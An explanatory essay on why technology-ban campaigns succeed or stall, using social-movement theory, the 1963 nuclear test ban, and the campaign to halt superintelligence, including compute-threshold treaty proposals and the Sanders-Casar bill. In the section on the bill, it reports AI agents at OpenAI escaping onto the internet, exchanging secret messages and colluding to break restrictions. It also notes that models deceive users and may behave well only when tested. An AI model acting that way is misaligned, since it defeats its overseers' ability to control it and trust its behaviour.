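# What Makes Movements to Ban a Technology Succeed or Stall, and What a Movement to Halt Superintelligence Would Need

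## What a technology prohibition movement is and how its success is measured

A technology prohibition movement is an organised, sustained public effort to make governments ban or halt the development or use of a technology. Such campaigns have targeted nuclear weapons tests, landmines, genetically modified crops, nuclear power and, most recently, superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across essentially all cognitive tasks. Some ended in treaties or national laws, while others, such as the American campaign of the early 1980s to freeze nuclear arsenals, drew very wide support but never got the measure they sought.

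Sociologists study campaigns to ban a technology as a type of social movement. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) defines political movements as actors and organisations that try to change society through the state by mobilising ordinary citizens for sustained action. This definition covers lobbying, lawsuits and press conferences as well as marches. It excludes public opinion, which is sensible because a majority can dislike a technology for years without anyone organising to stop it.

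### Kinds of prohibition

People use the word "ban" for several different measures. An outright ban forbids the technology itself, usually with no end date. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty obliges its members never to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel landmines. A moratorium, or pause, lasts until a set date or until stated conditions are met. In 1974, biologists put off certain gene-splicing experiments until a conference could work out safety rules. A restriction on use forbids only some applications of a technology. The 1963 test ban treaty barred its members from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere but allowed underground tests.

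A rule can also leave a technology legal but make it uneconomic, through taxes, licensing delays or safety requirements. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, asserts that onerous regulation essentially destroyed the American nuclear power industry. (The site accompanies a 2025 book that argues for halting superintelligence.) That claim is an opinion, and construction costs, cheap gas and slow growth in electricity demand are rival explanations. When a technology becomes uneconomic, it is hard to tell how much of its cost came from regulation.

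What a campaign has won depends on which of these measures is adopted. Opponents can wait out a moratorium, and somebody has to decide when the conditions for lifting it have been met. A restriction on use leaves the engineers and factories in place. A prohibition on development can still allow people to use what already exists. *If Anyone Builds It*, for example, calls for a stop to work on more capable AI but would let people keep today's chatbots.

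### Four theories of why movements succeed

*Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* (McCarthy and Zald, 1977) explains movements by their access to money, labour, organisation and outside help, such as the support Northern white liberals gave the civil rights movement in the South. Until the 1970s, most American sociologists had explained movements by people's sense of being deprived or wronged. McCarthy and Zald doubted this, and were willing to assume that any society always has enough discontent to support a movement if someone organises it and supplies the means. In one of their examples, a lobbying group created by the labour federation AFL-CIO organised the elderly only after the bill for Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, was before Congress.

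This theory, resource mobilisation, builds on a problem that the economist Mancur Olson posed. Everyone enjoys a collective good whether or not they helped to win it, so few people will take on the work and expense of winning it on their own. A ban is a nearly pure collective good, since an averted disaster spares supporters and bystanders alike. A campaign's success should therefore depend more on its budget, staff and patrons than on public fear. McCarthy and Zald called the theory partial, and they drew mainly on American left-wing organisations.

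The same campaign can do well in one decade and badly in the next for reasons other than money. Political opportunity theory attributes the difference to conditions outside the movement. The political scientist Sidney Tarrow defines opportunities, roughly, as consistent features of the political struggle that encourage people to take part in contentious politics. The sociologist Doug McAdam lists four: growing popular access to the political system, divisions within the elite, the availability of elite allies, and declining repression. If the theory is right, a ban becomes achievable when officials are divided over the technology or powerful insiders support the ban, and even a well-funded campaign achieves little when such opportunities are absent.

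The evidence for political opportunity theory is mixed. Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, tabulates eleven studies that tested the theory against alternatives; five supported it, four did not, and two fell in between. This is partly because researchers keep expanding what counts as an opportunity. Meyer proposes separating opportunities to mobilise people from opportunities to influence policy, because the two can move in opposite directions. For example, American activists against nuclear weapons reached their widest audiences when government policy looked most aggressive and officials had stopped listening, which was also when the activists were least likely to get what they wanted. Crowd size is therefore a poor measure of how close a movement is to winning a ban.

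A third body of work studies frames, the accounts of a problem, its culprits and its remedy that movements use to recruit and persuade people. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) distinguishes diagnostic framing (what is wrong and who is to blame), prognostic framing (what to do about it) and motivational framing (why you should join in). Peace groups in the 1980s quarrelled bitterly over the diagnosis. Some blamed the nuclear threat on runaway technology, others on moral decline, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, or one or both superpowers. These quarrels matter because a diagnosis limits which remedies seem reasonable. For example, a ban is a sensible demand if the problem is runaway technology, but a group that blames capitalism will probably think it misses the point.

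Benford also found that activists who dwelt on how severe and urgent the nuclear threat was came to doubt they could do anything about it. They worked around this doubt by appealing to duty. Any campaign that describes a technology as lethal to everyone will probably face the same problem.

The sociologist Edwin Amenta and various collaborators developed the theory of political mediation, which draws on each of these and rejects the idea that any tactic works everywhere. They argue that a movement gets results when officials see it as a help or a threat to their own goals, such as winning votes or protecting an agency's mission. Where the government and the relevant agency already lean towards the cause, a limited or symbolic protest, such as a march, may be enough to win a ban. Otherwise, the movement has to threaten something officials value, often their seats.

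For a national American movement with far-reaching goals they list five likely requirements:

- a favourable balance between the parties
- an issue already on the agenda
- strong organisation and mobilisation
- claims that both elites and the public find credible
- plausible means of punishing opponents and helping friends at elections

Their evidence for mediation comes from 45 articles, published between 2001 and 2009, that examined 54 movements or movement organisations. Fifty of the 54 analyses found some positive influence, and in 47 of those 50 the size of the effect depended on another factor, most often the partisan setting. The theory's weakness is that it is easier to explain an outcome by its setting afterwards than to predict it. It still provides one firm warning for movements against advanced AI, which involves both military matters and very large political or material stakes.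 Movements have trouble with issues of either kind because they attract powerful opponents.

Practitioners tend to combine the theories. In Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?*, Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest, names five ingredients of a successful movement: grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. The list includes grievances, which McCarthy and Zald had treated as less important, and adds trigger events, such as accidents or scandals, which organisers cannot schedule.

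### Gamson's 53 groups

The best-known measure of a movement's success comes from the sociologist William Gamson, whose book *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975) follows 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945. As Giugni (1994) explains in *The outcomes of social movements*, Gamson scored each group on two outcomes, acceptance and new advantages. A group gained acceptance if its antagonists came to treat it as a valid spokesman for legitimate interests, and it won new advantages if the people it acted for gained something during the challenge or its aftermath.

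The two scores give four possible outcomes. A group that wins both acceptance and new advantages has won a full response, and a group that wins neither has collapsed. If a group wins only acceptance, the outcome is co-optation, as when ministers put the campaigners on an advisory board and the technology goes ahead. If it wins only new advantages, the outcome is pre-emption, as when a government bans a technology but refuses to deal with the people who demanded the ban.

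Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several. So did groups that offered "selective incentives", meaning rewards that only participants receive, and groups that were bureaucratic, centralised and free of factions. Groups that used violence or other disruptive tactics succeeded more often, and groups that suffered violence succeeded less often. Political crises seemed to matter too. Most of these findings favour the view that a movement's success depends largely on how it organises and acts.

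Jack Goldstone reanalysed the same data in 1980 and found instead that organisation and tactics had no effect, and that success depended on broad national crises. Other reanalyses, which Giugni (2008) reviews in *Political, Biographical, and Cultural Consequences of Social Movements*, mostly supported Gamson's findings. One, by Steedly and Foley, linked success to specific and limited goals, allies, unity, a willingness to use sanctions, and goals that did not involve displacing the opponent. The last factor is a problem for prohibitionists, because closing a whole industry comes close to a displacement goal.

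The sample is the larger problem. Fifty-three cases are few for separating a dozen possible causes, and they are not independent, because one group's success may depend on another's. Many of the groups were trade unions, and a union that bargains with an employer over wages has little in common with a campaign to abolish a product. The finding on violence looks especially fragile, because Giugni notes that in studies of strikes, violent ones did worse than peaceful ones in Italy but better in France. The advantage of a narrow demand is better supported, since Steedly and Foley reached a similar result with stronger statistical methods.

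### Stages of success

Gamson's second measure asks, in effect, whether a group mainly achieved its goals. Amenta and colleagues think this works well for a movement with one goal, such as a ban on alcohol, and badly for a movement with broad aims, which can lose its programme and still win a good deal. Researchers now usually break policymaking into agenda-setting, the content of a bill, its passage and its implementation. With Gamson's acceptance at the front and a test of time at the end, this gives a five-step scale for technology bans:

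1. Recognition: officials, journalists and opponents treat the campaigners as a legitimate party.
2. Agenda: a legislature, ministry or international body takes up the demand, for example in hearings or a draft bill.
3. Formal policy: a law, treaty or binding order comes into force. It may contain the whole demand or only a partial concession.
4. Implementation: agencies enforce the rule and companies or armies change what they do.
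5. Durability: the rule outlasts the pressure that produced it.

Amenta and colleagues argue that protest has the most influence when the policy agenda is being set, and less at later stages. An organisation that can draw large crowds may be poorly equipped to draft legislation. They cite the Townsend Plan, a 1930s movement for old-age pensions, which quickly gained almost a million members but then could not present coherent testimony to Congress.

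Durability should be a separate step because a movement's gains may not last. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward, who studied protest by poor people, argued that authorities make concessions to quiet a disturbance and withdraw them once it subsides. Giugni reports that later tests of this thesis give no clear-cut answer. But American alcohol prohibition shows that a formal victory can be temporary. It became part of the constitution in 1919, and another amendment repealed it in 1933.

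### The claim that technologies cannot be stopped

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in the blog post *The Futility of Prohibition* (The Technium, 2006) that no such victory can last. Kelly looked for every large-scale prohibition of the past thousand years, counting official injunctions against a specific technology by a culture, religious group or nation, and found about forty. A few lasted for centuries, in ages when technology changed slowly, but later ones were shorter. In Kelly's view, a technology forbidden in one place thrives in another and eventually returns, so "prohibitions are in effect postponements."

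The historical data are weaker than the argument. Kelly's chart of how long bans last includes only bans that have ended. A ban that began in 1990 could appear on a chart drawn in 2006 only if it had collapsed within sixteen years, so recent bans would look short-lived even if bans were lasting as long as ever. The durations are also rough. In this essay Kelly says Japan abandoned the gun for one century, but elsewhere on The Technium he says two.

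Kelly claims only that nobody can eliminate a technology for good. He grants that a ban can delay a particular version of a technology, and that some people, such as the Amish, find the delay useful. The reply in If Anyone Builds It does not really contradict this, because governments slow down all of its examples (drugs, medical devices, housing and nuclear power) but none has disappeared.

The dispute is therefore about the value of delay, which differs from case to case. Harm from fallout and landmines accumulates, so a ban that holds for thirty years has prevented thirty years of harm, whatever happens next. If the feared harm is a single irreversible event, as with superintelligence, the value of a delay depends entirely on what people do with the time. Kelly's argument is mostly compatible with a campaign for a moratorium, but not with one for permanent abolition.

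### Why causes are hard to establish

If Kelly's count is roughly right, there have been only forty cases in a millennium, which is very little to generalise from, especially when they range from crossbows to the internet. The record is also incomplete, because people write histories of campaigns that won or at least grew large. A researcher who looks only at those cannot tell which of their features the forgotten failures shared. Meyer warns of this problem in work on political opportunity, where scholars often start from a successful mobilisation and then find the opening that must have preceded it. In the articles that Amenta and colleagues reviewed, 24 of the 54 movements examined belonged to just three families: labour, black civil rights and feminism. Only 3 of those 24 analyses found weak influence or none, while 13 of the other 30 found weak, absent or negative influence.

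Technologies also disappear for reasons unrelated to protest. The Technium essay concedes that many unwanted inventions fade because few people adopt them. If a campaign is running at the time, its members will take credit for the decline.

To show that a movement mattered, one has to show that the result would not have happened without it, and even a quick, visible win leaves room for doubt. In 1995 Shell planned to dispose of the Brent Spar, a disused oil installation, in the North Sea. Greenpeace called a boycott, German drivers avoided Shell's petrol stations, and the company dropped the plan within weeks. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, points out that one cannot rule out in advance that a third party, such as a senior politician, caused the reversal.

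Amenta and colleagues suggest that historians look for signs that a movement changed leaders' plans, the content of a proposal, the votes that decided it, or the speed and manner of its enforcement. The evidence is usually in testimony, news reports, internal papers and memoirs. Much of it does not exist yet for a campaign still under way.

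## Choosing a demand and the campaign against nuclear testing

Groups with a single demand did better in Gamson's data, but some single demands are much easier to win than others. Three properties seem to help. If the harm is visible, people will join a campaign without first trusting an expert's forecast. If the forbidden act is clearly defined, officials know what to prohibit and companies have fewer gaps to exploit. If outsiders can check compliance, a government can give up the technology without fearing that a rival has secretly kept it.

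The campaign against nuclear testing (1954–1963) made a demand that only partly met these conditions. A nuclear explosion is about as clear an act as a treaty could forbid. Explosions in the atmosphere also spread radioactive dust, which frightened people, and foreign governments could detect them from a distance. But explosions deep underground released little dust, and seismologists at the time could not reliably tell the smaller ones from earthquakes. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere but allowed them underground.

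### Making fallout visible

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on the *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese fishing boat outside the official danger zone. All 23 crew members got radiation sickness, and the radio operator died that September. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Power of Protest*, traces Japan's antinuclear movement to the atomic bombings of 1945, but the *Lucky Dragon* incident drew far more people to it. A petition that began in one district of Tokyo gathered about 30 million signatures.

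In most other countries nobody could see or feel fallout, so scientists had to draw attention to it. In 1957 Linus Pauling, an American chemist with a Nobel Prize, began a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests. He presented it to the United Nations in January 1958, signed by more than 9,000 scientists from over forty countries. Other scientists, most prominently the physicist Edward Teller, replied that fallout added very little to the radiation people already received from natural sources. Both sides had a point, since the added risk to each person was tiny but the tests exposed almost everyone on Earth.

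A survey in St. Louis measured fallout in children's baby teeth. Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in children's bones and teeth because it behaves like calcium in the body. In December 1958 a committee of scientists and residents began asking parents to send in the teeth, and families eventually donated about 300,000. The physician Louise Reiss, who directed the survey, reported in the journal *Science* in 1961 that strontium-90 had risen in the teeth of children born in the early 1950s. The survey measured exposure, not illness, so it could not settle how many people fallout would kill. But it gave parents physical evidence that fallout from the tests had reached their own children.

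The main American organisation, the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), started in 1957. Its founders included Norman Cousins, the editor of *Saturday Review*. They meant it to be temporary, but a full-page advertisement in *The New York Times* that November drew a large response, and by the following summer SANE had about 130 chapters and 25,000 members. Many members wanted general disarmament, and they campaigned against testing because a test ban looked like an achievable first step.

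### The dispute over underground tests

In the autumn of 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended testing and opened talks in Geneva on a permanent ban. Experts from both blocs had agreed that summer that a network of about 170 land stations, plus some ships, could police such a ban. New American data soon suggested that they had been too optimistic about detecting underground explosions. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that a country could cheat by setting off a bomb in a huge underground cavity, which would muffle the shock by a factor of up to 300.

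American negotiators therefore wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, which Soviet leaders regarded as espionage. According to a chronology in Time, the Soviet Union offered three inspections in August 1960, in reply to an American suggestion of 20. It withdrew that offer in November 1961, complaining of "NATO spies", and two months later it walked out of the three-power talks after 353 meetings. By February 1963 the Americans had come down to seven inspections, and the Soviet side was again talking of two or three.

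President Eisenhower had also tried to get around the problem in February 1960 by proposing a threshold, which would ban only underground tests that caused a tremor above magnitude 4.75, because monitors could probably identify explosions of that size. Soviet negotiators were willing to discuss this if all sides also suspended smaller tests. The leaders might have reached a deal at a summit that May, but it collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane.

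In the same month, Senator Thomas Dodd, who was looking for communists in the peace movement, questioned Henry Abrams, the organiser of a large SANE rally at Madison Square Garden. Abrams refused to answer, and Cousins removed him. SANE's board then barred communists from membership. Several New York chapters left, and Pauling withdrew his sponsorship. Supporters of the purge thought that a communist label would cut off SANE's access to officials in Washington, while critics thought that SANE had carried out the purge Dodd wanted. Cousins kept his access to the White House, which later proved useful, but SANE lost some of its most active members.

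The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. A small group of women in Washington responded by calling a one-day strike for 1 November. The organisers estimated that 50,000 women in 60 cities took part. The new group, Women Strike for Peace, kept no membership lists and refused to screen anyone for communist ties. When a congressional committee summoned some of the group's members in December 1962, they brought babies and flowers to the hearing, and much of the press mocked the congressmen.

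### The treaty of 1963

The petitions and marches had not produced an agreement by October 1962, when the two superpowers came close to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Wittner notes in *Looking Back* that the crisis gave the test-ban effort new impetus. That December Cousins went to Moscow. According to American University, Kennedy had asked him to help convince Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev that the president also wanted an arms control treaty, and Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours.

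The talks soon stalled again over the number of inspections. Khrushchev had offered three, apparently believing Washington would accept, but Kennedy refused. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Cousins told the American secretary of state that a Soviet contact named Zhukov had claimed Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, said two or three inspections would be enough. Zhukov also claimed that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked". Cousins returned to Moscow in April 1963 to present the affair as what Wittner calls an "honest misunderstanding".

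Back in Washington, Cousins urged Kennedy to make a dramatic gesture. According to Wittner's essay in Foreign Policy In Focus, Cousins wrote part of the conciliatory speech that Kennedy gave at American University that June, and Khrushchev liked it. Negotiators met in Moscow in July and finished in less than two weeks. They could move so fast because they had set aside underground tests and the question of inspections that came with them.

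Kennedy still needed two-thirds of the Senate. He encouraged Cousins and others to form a citizens' committee for ratification, and he reassured the military chiefs by promising an active programme of underground testing. On 24 September 1963 the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

### How much the movement caused

Wittner considers the antinuclear movement a potent political force, and at least one insider agreed. The Arms Control Association's *The Power of Women Strike for Peace* reports that Wiesner later gave the credit for persuading Kennedy to Women Strike for Peace, SANE and Pauling, "not to the arms controllers inside government". His account is more credible because he was well placed to know and was passing over close colleagues. But he gave it after the event, and it covers only Kennedy, one of the two leaders who had to agree.

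There is also good evidence that the governments had their own reasons for wanting a treaty. The former diplomat James Goodby points out in a Hoover Institution paper that a comprehensive test ban had been one of Eisenhower's goals since 1958, and that by April 1961 Kennedy had decided to keep pursuing it. Women Strike for Peace was founded months later. Some diplomatic historians attribute the treaty mainly to great-power bargaining. Marc Trachtenberg, for instance, sees it as part of a wider settlement that kept West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons. Kennedy was also worried about a Chinese bomb. Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, and had no domestic peace movement capable of removing him.

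Declassified papers collected by the National Security Archive support both views. They identify four concerns behind the American negotiating position: world public opinion, pressure from allies, the state of the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of nuclear weapons. A protest movement could affect the first two but had little influence on the others.

The movement's effect probably varied by stage. It seems to have had the most influence in putting testing on the agenda, since the outcry over fallout began four years before the Geneva talks. Protest could not prevent the moratorium from ending in 1961, and the Cuban missile crisis had more influence on the timing of the final deal. The treaty's content is harder to explain, because governments would have banned atmospheric tests whether they wanted to calm the public or simply could not agree on inspections.

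Cousins is also a difficult case, because he was a leader of the movement but went to Moscow with Kennedy's blessing. Pietrobon (2016), drawing on secret White House recordings, argues that historians had overlooked Cousins's important role in 1962 and 1963, when he twice served as Kennedy's emissary. This fits the theory of political mediation, in which a movement has influence when officials find it useful.

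### What the partial concession cost

A partial concession may reduce the pressure for the rest of a demand. The 1963 treaty ended American, Soviet and British tests in the atmosphere, which accounted for nearly all the fallout, although France and China did not join and tested above ground for years afterward. The treaty did little to slow weapons development. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its roughly 1,000 nuclear tests after the treaty, almost all of them underground.

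Meanwhile, the movement shrank. Boyer (1984), in *From Activism to Apathy*, dates a period of public indifference to nuclear weapons from the Senate vote to the late 1970s. Many supporters had joined because of strontium-90 in milk, and the treaty solved that problem. Campaigners for disarmament could no longer point to strontium-90 building up in children's teeth.

In Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, Wittner attributes the movement's decline to the treaty, exhaustion, better relations with the Soviet Union and the pull of the campaign against the Vietnam War. Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament was already losing strength before the treaty, which suggests that some decline would have happened without it.

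The activists had no clearly better option. No comprehensive ban was on offer in 1963, and rejecting the treaty would have meant more fallout. They could have campaigned on the danger of nuclear war instead of contaminated milk, but they would probably have had fewer supporters. Crowds on that scale did not return in America until the nuclear freeze campaign, almost two decades later.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

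The campaign to halt superintelligence made its best-known demand on 22 October 2025, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supported building it. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists among the signatories the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

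The Statement resembles Pauling's petition in relying on eminent names, but its demand is much less precise. People in 1958 knew what a nuclear test was, but superintelligence does not exist yet, and its opponents disagree about what it means. Some mean AI that far exceeds humans at every cognitive task, and others mean AI that exceeds humans at most of them. The condition for lifting the ban is also vague, because the Statement does not specify who would measure the consensus or how large it would have to be.

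This vagueness lets Bannon and Hinton support the same petition, though they would probably not agree on a regulator, a treaty or a limit on computing power. A petition can leave out the details of a law, but a sympathetic legislator would still need to know exactly what to prohibit.

The harm is also less visible than fallout was. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes how, in July 2026, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Campaigners can point to such incidents as evidence that companies can lose control of their systems, but nobody fell ill as the *Lucky Dragon*'s crew did. Campaigners still need several steps of argument to get from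 a hacking incident to the end of humanity, and a listener can reject any of them.

### Compute limits as a stand-in for the outcome

A ban on an outcome is hard to enforce before the outcome occurs. Inspectors cannot confirm that a system is superintelligent until somebody has built and tested it, and by then the danger exists. A violation of the test ban, by contrast, would have been one more explosion, which other governments could have detected and responded to. If advocates of a halt are right about superintelligence, governments may have no chance to respond to the first violation.

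They reply that governments should regulate something measurable that comes earlier. The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, proposes hard caps on the computing power developers may use to train and run AI systems. Only a handful of companies make the specialised chips this requires, so governments could enforce the caps through the supply chain and through security features in the chips. Chip production would be a chokepoint, a place where pressure on a few actors stops the whole activity.

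The most detailed version is a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 to show what the prohibition in the Statement could look like in practice. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt. A coalition led by the United States and China would sort training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that they use:

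- above 10^24 operations, training is illegal
- between 10^22 and 10^24, developers need approval and the coalition monitors the run
- below 10^22, no restrictions apply

The upper limit is strict. By the draft's own estimates, training DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models from 2025, took about four and five times as much computation as the limit allows, respectively. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another with that much computation.

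To check compliance, the coalition would first locate the world's existing AI chips, using sales records, intelligence, electricity consumption and whistleblowers. It would then track every new chip from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones.

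Rough arithmetic shows why the line is there. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training, and a good training run achieves perhaps half of that. Sixteen of them would need about four years to reach 10^24 operations, so a small hidden cluster could not quickly produce a forbidden model. But it could pass 10^22 in about two weeks, so the lower limit would be much easier to evade.

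The draft asks for more intrusive inspections than the Americans ever asked of Khrushchev. The Soviet Union refused 20 inspections, whereas inspectors under this agreement would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. But large data centres are expensive, use a lot of power and are hard to hide, so a government would have less reason to fear a secret data centre than a secret explosion in a cavern.

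The more serious weakness is that computation is only a proxy for danger. Eisenhower's limit of magnitude 4.75 was based on what seismographs could identify, and a test just below it was still a test of a nuclear bomb. Scher and colleagues set their limit low because, as they admit, nobody knows how much computation a dangerous AI would need. Better algorithms also let developers get more capability from the same computation every year, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly capable AI.

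Companies can also find ways around a ban that targets a proxy. When Congress banned "assault weapons" in 1994, it defined many of them by features such as bayonet mounts and flash suppressors, and manufacturers kept selling similar rifles without those features. An AI company could likewise look for ways to improve a model without doing anything that counts as training.

Scher and colleagues respond by letting the coalition change the limits and by restricting research that advances towards superintelligence. This closes part of the gap but brings back the original difficulty. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to judge whether a piece of mathematics advances towards superintelligence, and researchers can do mathematics almost anywhere. The draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to monitor research. The reply to the objection is therefore good as long as progress depends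 on very large numbers of chips, and it weakens the longer governments wait.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

American legislators took up the demand in September 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and released its text on 23 September. After the announcement, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described support for the bill as unclear, but took the proposal as a sign that Sanders sees an audience for much more aggressive AI policy.

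In March Sanders had proposed a moratorium on data centres. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) includes warnings about AI from Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in its findings. A data centre does well on all three tests because neighbours can see it, legislators can define it in law and inspectors can visit it. But stopping construction does nothing about the chips already running, so the September bill deals with AI systems directly.

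The bill's central definition changed within three weeks. The summary released with the announcement, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Sanders and Casar), covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Critics could have argued that this described products already on sale. *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the later text as requiring a system to beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Both definitions are based on outcomes, so the bill adds two measures that would apply earlier.

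One proposal is a pause on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more. That threshold is ten times the limit in the draft treaty and would not cover DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

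The other measure concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Roll Call reports that the bill would ban systems that display them, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the department to watch. The difference matters because current models already lie to their users, as Scher and colleagues note, and a ban on any system capable of deceit, read literally, would cover much of the industry. The department would have to decide how much deceit to allow, and evaluators would need tests that a deceptive model could not pass by behaving well during testing.

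Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, or the "corporate death penalty". The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which assumes that humans would still be able to destroy it.

A law of this kind binds only one country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. To address this, the sponsors would direct the government to seek international agreements and to use export controls in the meantime. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the tech industry, objected to a mandatory domestic pause without such an agreement.

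Sanders's office also presents the bill as a way to hold AI companies to their own promises. It quotes OpenAI's statement that it would "halt further development" if its technology outran its ability to operate safely, along with similar commitments from Meta and Anthropic. Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill.

Other reactions were less favorable. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that generally opposes strict technology regulation, called a ban "a profound mistake". Its president, Daniel Castro, argued in the ITIF (2026) statement that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on AI risk and might have been an ally, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would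 ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules.

If Congress does act, it may well pass something weaker. A law with only voluntary guidelines, for example, could drain support from the campaign as the 1963 treaty did, but unlike the treaty, which removed fallout, it would not remove a danger. The Sanders-Casar pause poses a milder form of the same risk, because it would end once the department had staff and rules, whether or not anyone had learned to control more advanced systems.

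## Building an organisation and the nuclear freeze campaign

The Sanders-Casar bill has a text and sponsors, but most legislators have no pressing reason to support it. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, met the same problem in Brussels in February 2026. Da Rui and Fournes report in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support. Many of Bricmont's voters may already have been worried about AI, but if voters never write, call or turn up, a politician can't cite their concern when colleagues and lobbyists object.

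Movement infrastructure makes such voters visible and lets organisers call on them again. It consists of local chapters, trained organisers, member lists, a decision-making procedure, lobbying staff and message discipline. The American campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals, which ran from 1980 to 1987, had a very large network of local groups but a weak central organisation, and both affected what it could win.

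### How infrastructure turns sympathy into pressure

Local chapters matter because legislators represent places. A national petition with 100,000 names may include only a few hundred people in any one district, and the legislator there cannot tell whether they care enough to change their votes. Miller (2026), *One year of PauseAI UK*, written by the group's director, describes a better arrangement, in which every member of Parliament has 20 volunteers in the constituency who all come to the same meeting. The model is the American sugar lobby. One politician who opposed it recalled five weeks of phone calls, some from people who made pumps or boxes for sugar producers.

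The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that politicians judge a movement by its worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Actions that take little effort are good evidence of numbers but poor evidence of commitment. For example, PauseAI's email tool, Activoice, lets a supporter send a personalised message to a representative in under a minute. Da Rui and Fournes argue that representatives give more weight to the number of such messages than to their wording. This is probably true, but a politician who knows how little effort each message took may give less weight to the number too.

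A movement needs trained organisers to get people to do anything difficult. Doug McAdam studied applicants to Freedom Summer, a dangerous 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi. Nearly all of them believed in the cause, but those who went had more ties to other participants and more experience of activism than those who withdrew. So while advertising can spread an opinion, people usually need to be asked by someone they trust before they will take a risk or give up their weekends. A small staff cannot know thousands of people, so to grow, an organisation has to train volunteers who recruit and train others.

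Member lists are just as necessary, because organisers who don't collect phone numbers from a crowd have to assemble the next one from scratch. PauseAI had no figures for participation in its campaigns until it introduced Activoice.

Lobbying staff follow the wording of bills, so they can catch a clause added in committee that makes a resolution ineffective. Few people at a rally will hear of the change before the vote. If members have not agreed on who may decide whether to accept the weaker text, a compromise can split them, as SANE's ban on communists did in 1960.

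Message discipline keeps the demand recognisable as new people arrive. A founding director of PauseAI Australia, commenting on the essay by da Rui and Fournes, estimated that about half of those who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. If new members each made a different demand, a legislator could grant the easiest one and claim to have responded.

### Forsberg's call and the town meetings

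Randall Forsberg was an American defence researcher who had learned the subject at a peace research institute in Stockholm. In December 1979 she told a conference of peace groups in Louisville, Kentucky, that they should unite behind a single proposal instead of each opposing a different weapon. The following spring she circulated the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and aircraft designed mainly to deliver them.

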